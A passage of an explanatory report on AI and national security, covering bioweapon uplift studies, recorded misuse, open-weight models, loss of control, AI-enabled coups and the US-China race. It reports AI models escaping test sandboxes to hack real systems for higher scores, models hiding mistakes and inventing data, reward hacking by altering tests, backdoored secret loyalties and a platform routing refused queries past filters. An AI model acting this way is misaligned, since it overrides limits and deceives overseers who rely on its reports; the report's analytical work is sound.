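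Nobody carried out these plans, so the experts could only guess what would have happened. The more sceptical of two expert panels gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

### Tests by companies and governments

Developers and government institutes also test models directly, which is quicker than recruiting hundreds of people. Anthropic found that its model Claude could outscore specialists on virology troubleshooting questions from their own fields, but the company accepts that a quiz cannot show whether the knowledge helps anyone in practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reports that AI agents beat the median expert at some laboratory-automation tasks and at evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders.

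Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a non-expert with AI was almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as one with only the internet. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help. These findings are more worrying than the result from Hong and colleagues, but writing a workable protocol is easier than carrying it out.

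Most of these trials recruited beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A disaffected graduate student may therefore represent the threat better than a complete novice, but the trials provide much less evidence about such people. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between such tests and an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is wide because a model's score doesn't measure how many people want to make a weapon or whether they could buy what they need.

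### Recorded misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. All were working scientists, several in state-backed programmes, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but Anthropic's filters limited the work to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour.

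The filters were easier to avoid than to break. One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the operator in May 2026, but it returned within days.

The published evidence does not fully support Andrew Weber's description of the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, which The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber, of the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the cases before publication. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A company's records can prove an attempt, but not how many people the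 company failed to catch or what they did with other companies' models.

The evidence is stronger outside biology. Anthropic reports that a lone activist and various individual criminals hacked many victims in campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. A cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. Claude's role was close to that of the malicious mentor Mitre described, although the cell's members already had engineering skills and the rocket was a conventional weapon.

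### What still stands in the way

Hackers need no rare materials and can test their code immediately, but someone making a biological or chemical weapon has to obtain the ingredients without alerting a supplier, do the laboratory work, make enough of the agent and find a way to spread it. The volunteers in the 2025 trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, so they didn't have to obtain the ingredients themselves. Fearon suspects that large-scale production and delivery have been an important obstacle for terrorists, partly because authorities can detect that work more easily.

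As an illustration, suppose an attack has four stages (design, materials, laboratory work and delivery) and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. If AI raises the odds to 90% for design and laboratory work but doesn't change the other two, the overall chance rises 81-fold to 0.81%. Any single attempt would still almost certainly fail, but across 100 separate attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 1% to about 56%. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and alarmists is therefore about how many people would try.

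*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that many scientists think existing safeguards are enough. It also describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery program, run in reverse, produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Sceptics can fairly answer that making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and can point out that no public case shows a novice using AI to make a weapon capable of killing large numbers of people.

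Biologists at SecureBio, which studies these risks, think sceptics rely too heavily on lab inexperience as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The sceptics' point about delivery is weakest for contagious diseases, because an agent that spreads from person to person does not need large-scale production. Fearon singles out such agents as the possible danger from AGI.

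### Mass subversion

Fearon's other main worry is propaganda that leaves people unable to trust one another or their government. He expects something similar to what social media has already done, with more groups living in separate versions of reality and more people doubting everyone. This would make it harder for a society to act together on anything, including the risks of AI. He thinks it fanciful that an AGI could persuade huge majorities to adopt its owner's opinions.

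An AISI study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, tested what makes AI persuasive in conversation. How developers trained and prompted a model mattered more than whether it tailored its messages to the individual, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The New York Times reports that in a real campaign, Russian state media used Claude to produce propaganda disguised as independent reporting. The campaign shows intent and low cost, but its output is a poor measure of how many people it persuaded. Fearon himself says that this kind of subversion does not need much help from AI.

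### Restricting access or building resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists through non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Technical safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks. Prevention matters because a single successful attack could kill millions, and society is not ready to withstand one.

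Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but thinks nonproliferation would fail. Training the most advanced model takes an enormous number of chips, so a government can watch the few companies able to do it. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the job, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that controls on nuclear weapons were very costly and were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

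Toner calls the time between a model's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to make society harder to hurt. Her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier, adding that restrictions also block beneficial uses.

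The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Toner supports short delays before developers release dangerous abilities, and she suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation want little more than that. She also admits that the delay may be too short if AI advances very fast. The camps mainly disagree about whether restriction can be a permanent defence or can only buy time, and Toner has the better argument on that question. Her approach depends on governments using the time well, however, and they often postpone preparing for rare disasters.

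### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it. The developer can no longer monitor requests or ban users who misuse the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that running capable models on local hardware ends any prospect of detecting misuse or enforcing safeguards, and that methods borrowed from nuclear verification will therefore not be enough.

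A developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. That doubled its failures, but it still scored well above the previous model's 33%. Hacking is so close to ordinary programming that a good programmer can probably work out much of what the missing material contained.

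Harmful capabilities may be easier to separate from useful ones in biology. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, although someone with the missing data might be able to undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. Keeping a model private also has limits. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate restricted biology software from what its developers have published. If they can, restricting access to the original will offer much less protection.

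Toner's buffer also looks short. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. These models need far better hardware than a laptop, which leaves some extra time, but an attacker can rent that hardware. By comparison, even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months to get from a genetic sequence to authorisation. Delaying the release of weights by a year would help a great deal if governments spent the year preparing, and filtering training data is a reasonable extra precaution, but neither would keep such abilities scarce for long.

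### What this does to relations between states

Deterrence by punishment works on an attacker who can be found and has something to lose. A government has cities, an army and usually a wish to stay in power. A small group planning mass murder may have none of these, and may expect to die. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis which holds that denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred. The analysis recommends nine layers of defence because no single layer covers both kinds of attacker.

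Finding the attacker may be the harder part. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. An outbreak of a disease that already circulates might not look like an attack. In the meantime, a government under pressure to respond could blame a rival. A rival could also use a group with deniable ties to carry out an attack it would not dare to make openly. AI would make both problems worse by increasing the number of plausible suspects.

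States can also hold one another responsible for the groups they shelter, as the United States did when it overthrew the Taliban for harbouring al-Qaeda. A government's responsibility is much less clear if a terrorist uses a model that one of its companies gave away.

Rivals still have good reason to help each other here, because a contagious disease could reach both. Fearon compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a US-China dialogue whose members have explored whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. Fearon warns that biology will be harder to police than uranium, because the same research also produces medicines, and forbidden work is hard to spot. Moonshot's filtering at least shows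 that a Chinese developer will give up some performance to limit misuse. Fearon expects even less cooperation against propaganda, which states are themselves tempted to use.

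## Could AI systems, or the few people who run them, turn against the state?

Filters and export controls can keep some dangerous AI away from terrorists and foreign armies, but they don't address two dangers that begin inside the organisations that build and run it. One is that AI systems might act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody might be able to stop them in time, which security planners call loss of control. The other is that a few people might use obedient AI systems to seize power. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of loss of control, but it also makes AI more useful for a coup.

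### Why a trained system may pursue the wrong goal

Developers shape a frontier model's goals through training rather than writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the model attempts a task many times. Developers score the results and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a proxy for what they want, and a capable model may find a way to raise it that they never intended. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests.

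Rendall and colleagues also describe a problem that is harder to detect. Training rewards a model for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. They cite an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. It learned to reach the coin every time, but when the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the far right. They could not have predicted this from its training scores, because getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward. Frontier models are harder to check because they can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

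An AI system that pursues the wrong goal in a video game is harmless. The worry about more capable systems is that more money, computing power and time would help them achieve almost any long-term goal, and shutting them down would stop them from achieving it. A system could therefore resist its operators without hating them or being conscious.

This argument describes what would be useful to a good planner, and it does not establish that real systems will behave this way. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident in either direction. They also report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Ben Goertzel has suggested that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational.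 Rendall and colleagues reply that even a machine that understood those values might not act on them.

Security planners treat such a system as a possible actor, and not just as faulty equipment, because it could adapt its plans in response to theirs. An AI agent might copy itself to other computers, break into important systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade someone to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues repeat Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its own code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Intelligence services would then face something like a defector, but with copies running in several countries at once. They might also have no idea what it valued, which would make it very hard to deter or bargain with.

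Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should act before such a system exists. They want scientists to help define levels of ability beyond which developers would need permission to proceed. They think this would require cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies.

### What happened in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI had been testing how well two models could exploit software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking. The models escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and broke into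 Hugging Face to find material that would raise their test scores. They gained access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. The models had been told the test environment was sealed, but somebody had mistakenly left it connected to the internet, and the models attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced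 a fourth case in September.

The Australian case is the most useful for judging how a government would cope, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of the government's emails in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

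OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

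Both the company and the government were slow, but the company's delay was about nine times as long. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been affected. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027.

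On 16 September OpenAI reported six more cases of models that had tried to hide mistakes, invented data or acted without permission. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes the company's admission that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". A month later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. According to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company rated two of them critical, though it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

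The American response was milder than the Australian one. The White House said it was monitoring the Hugging Face breach (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The FTC's investigation and the Super Intelligence Force's plan for a reporting system came later. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach. California and New York have laws on reporting AI incidents, but Booth explains that these cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that an earlier version would have covered the breach and that companies lobbied to weaken it. Under these thresholds, the public will hear about most escapes only if the company chooses to disclose them.

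### What the incidents do not show

Experts disagree about whether the Hugging Face models had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that they had not, because the models were asked to do something and did it by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests AI for deception, thinks the term fits because breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Neither claims that the models had developed malicious goals of their own.

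That distinction helps predict what a system will do next. A model chasing a test score has no reason to continue once it has the answers, while a model that sought power for its own sake would have no such stopping point. The agents moved their operations between online services to keep the attack going, but they seem to have done so for the sake of the test. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they planned to survive shutdown or to harm anyone.

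The incidents are also weak evidence of how a well-guarded system would behave. OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' safeguards, and Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed because it had a connection for downloading software. Physically separating such tests from the internet would probably have prevented the breach.

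Companies run these systems on such an enormous scale that even three breaches in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, could mean many breaches overall. The true rate may also be higher, because a retrospective search can only find what the records captured. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before, and that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find. The incidents are strong evidence that leading companies can lose track of what their agents are doing for weeks or months, though only weak evidence that AI will try to take over. Competition gives these companies a reason not to fix their poor oversight.

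### RAND's robot insurgency

In spring 2025, before any of this happened, RAND began testing how American officials might respond to a much worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with two turns and lasting two hours. The players took the roles of the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

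In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

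The four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Seven of these officials were at the level of the principals they were playing. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The number of officials ranged from one of the 12 players in the third run to every player in the fourth.

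The main finding was that the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

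A president could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it to help shut down networks, so a wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible could ruin the best response in the second. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed players towards more aggressive options. Players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

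Most of the gaps the players named were practical. The government could not quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system or trace its owner, and most of the people who could do so work for private companies. It had no good way to shut down particular robots or vehicles without shutting down all of them, and some would be foreign-made. Players wanted backups for systems such as finance, food and health care, a way to communicate that the AI could not have compromised, and a back channel to China set up in advance. They also wanted rules of engagement for an enemy that operates in computer networks. Their ideas for counterattack ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would wreck electronics over a wide area. Players who discussed the public's role could not agree whether citizens should smash dangerous machines or leave them alone because the recovery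 might depend on them.

An exercise like this can show what officials would ask for and which plans do not exist, but not how likely a robot insurgency is, because RAND assumed one. Players unsurprisingly cared about identifying the attacker, since the designers withheld that information in the first turn. The designers also adjusted the scenario between runs, and nobody faced any consequences for a bad decision. The finding that responses conflict is better supported than the rest, because it follows from the options themselves and came up in all four groups.

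The 2026 breaches provide some evidence of the attribution problem outside the exercise. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI told it. OpenAI and Anthropic could identify their agents partly because they had records of what the agents had done. If an agent were running on stolen or rented computers, there might be no company able to admit responsibility, and a government would have much less help in deciding which row of RAND's table applied.

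### When the machines obey

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

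A coup has always needed many people to fight, guard, administer and keep quiet, and each of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems did that work, one person or a very small group might be able to seize power, even in an established democracy.

Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one AI system run all 20 units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance is close to 90%. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch one another and plotters try to win over waverers by making success look inevitable. But persuading officers takes time and risks exposure, and plotters can avoid both if an AI system's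 designers have already made it loyal to them.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. In the most open, a head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation.

A company's leaders could instead train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would pass every security test, the armed forces would install it in robots and command systems, and it would later help the leaders take power. AI systems that help to train their successors could pass the loyalty on. This is technically plausible. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert flaws when the year was 2024, and that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model to respond to a date is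 still far easier than giving it a loyalty that would guide a complicated plan for years.

The last route does not require the AI to have any special loyalty. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, weapons design and strategy, gaining power step by step until they could stage a coup. Companies already run internal versions of their AI that outsiders cannot use, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one of these.

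### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to set and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, check those models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that nobody has exclusive use. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask for checks within companies, within countries and between countries, to stop a chief executive, a political faction or a single state from gaining sole control.

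The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved mild versions of both sides' fears. The government did not want a supplier that could influence military AI from within, and Anthropic did not want to give the state a tool for mass surveillance of its own citizens. Buying from several suppliers eases the Pentagon's worry but not Anthropic's, because a leader who wants obedient AI can choose the most compliant company.

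Sceptics can point out that no one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and that software cannot occupy a parliament. A plotter will still need soldiers until armed forces have large numbers of robots, and armed forces are slow to reorganise. This is a good reason to think a fully automated coup is not an immediate danger. Before one is possible, however, AI could help an elected leader watch opponents or run ministries after uncooperative officials have resigned.

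Rival companies are another obstacle. If they catch up within months, exclusive access may not last long enough to be decisive, and their models could help expose the plot. That protection depends on developers releasing their models, and it weakens if a company keeps its best one secret and uses it to build the next. Sharing the model more widely would help, but it would also give more people the chance to steal or misuse it.

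Plotters would also have to trust the AI system they used. If it had learned the wrong goal, it might fail to do what they wanted, or use the powers they gave it to pursue that goal after they had dismissed the people who could have stopped it. This risk should deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could attempt a coup anyway and lose control of the AI.

A rule that military AI must obey the law is the most obvious safeguard, but it may be the hardest to design. Leaders who seize power often claim legal authority, and South Korea's constitution does allow a president to declare martial law. An AI system guarding parliament on the night the president did so would have had to decide within minutes whether the declaration was valid. Its designers could make it wait for a court or the legislature to confirm such an order. That would have worked well in Seoul, but the same delay could be disastrous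 during a real invasion.

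## Are the United States and China racing to AGI, and what does racing do to safety?

Fixing a model that breaks out of its test environment takes time. A company that expects a rival to overtake it next month has a reason not to take that time, and a government that expects the same of another country has a reason not to require it. The evidence indicates that American companies are racing one another to AGI and that Chinese companies are close behind with far fewer chips, but that neither government has made reaching AGI first its official policy. Many people in Washington go further and believe that the United States and China are already racing each other to AGI.

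### What each government says and does

Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will keep leading. His administration has not settled what winning would mean. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that important officials under President Biden expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly and to give whoever got it first permanent dominance, so they set out to slow China down. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction", and David Sacks has described winning as getting the world to run on American technology. These beliefs lead to opposite trade policies, because a country that wants to be everyone's supplier sells its chips, while one that expects a single invention to settle the contest keeps them at home.

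China's AI policy documents are mostly about the economy. According to Transformer, the AI Plus policy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and China's main planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan of March 2026 goes a little further, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't choose a path or set a date. China also hasn't gathered its scarce chips into one national project, which it would probably have to do to build AGI by the method American companies use. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers consider today's approach to AI a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it.

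### The gap in chips and the gap in models

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a rule that limited access to American AI technology in much of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip designed for that market, but it allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for giving the US government a quarter of the revenue.

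Chinese companies could also use advanced chips in foreign data centres without importing any. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an American rule that since 19 November 2026 has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. In early December, Congress was weighing stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

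The United States has much more computing power than China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure compares two sites, so it may misstate the gap between the two countries. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

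The models are much closer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The full gap is probably wider, because American companies keep stronger models for their own use.

Supporters of chip controls can point to Moonshot's fears, which would make little sense if chips did not matter, and critics can point to the three months. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the restrictions may have stimulated Chinese innovation as much as they held it back. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI depend on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The most likely interpretation is that the controls have limited how many copies of a model Chinese companies can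 run more than how good their best model is. That would matter most if AI took over AI research, because the country with more chips could then run more AI researchers.

### Who built the story of a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American actors largely created the story of a race. He and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article, trace how companies cited competition with China to argue for contracts, public money and lighter regulation. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in 2017, warning them that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action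 Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests on subjects from data centres to copyright. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that officials and commentators created much of the talk of a cold war by treating AI as a national security issue. When a congressional commission proposed an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence threadbare.

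China may still be racing to AGI, even if that claim is useful to the people who make it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese laboratories could hardly have stayed within months of the frontier without trying. A shortage of chips would also push them towards efficiency and practical uses whatever their ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money to bet everything on computing power. China's restraint may therefore partly reflect limited chips and money. A government would also be unlikely to disclose a secret AGI programme in a five-year plan.

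Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The evidence for the race among companies is much stronger. The leading American firms say openly that AGI is their goal and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, while the Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including the proceeds of its stock market listing.

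Beijing's policy could change quickly, and American talk of a race might help to change it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that such rhetoric could encourage careless work and make conflict more likely. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opened with a reference to a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

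### How theft and copying shrink a lead

Lawfare also points out that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. Whoever reaches AGI first may not stay ahead for long, because a model is much easier to copy than a fighter aircraft or a uranium plant. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of months of training.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any quick fix could raise them to level four or five. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, makes a similar point in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI in 2023, and American prosecutors later charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

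A rival can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it costs far less than working out independently how to produce those answers.

Suppose an American company would be twelve months ahead of a rival if nobody copied anything, but the rival steals each new model four months after the company finishes it. The lead in quality falls to four months, plus however long the rival needs to get the stolen model working. But with a tenth of the chips, the rival can run only a tenth as many copies. It also has to steal again to get the next model, unless it has learned to build one.

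According to a Lowy Institute commentary, Chinese laboratories would likely follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, just as the Soviet Union followed the United States to the atomic bomb. A lead that competitors can close in four months is also hard to use for safety, because a company that pauses that long to test its model may lose its lead.

### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the connection between leads and safety mathematically. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success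 at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but every precaution gives the second team an opening. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It has to compare two outcomes:

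- If it overtakes, its AI works with probability *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff is *s* − Δ.
- If it concedes, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is worth 1 − *e* to the loser, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

Conceding is at least as good when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

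With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With *e* = 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. In the second case, the runner-up's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it overtakes with an AI that has a 30% chance of working or stays behind and has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Disaster at *e* = 1 | Disaster at *e* = 0.4 | Disaster at *e* = 0.2 |
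| --- | --- | --- | --- |
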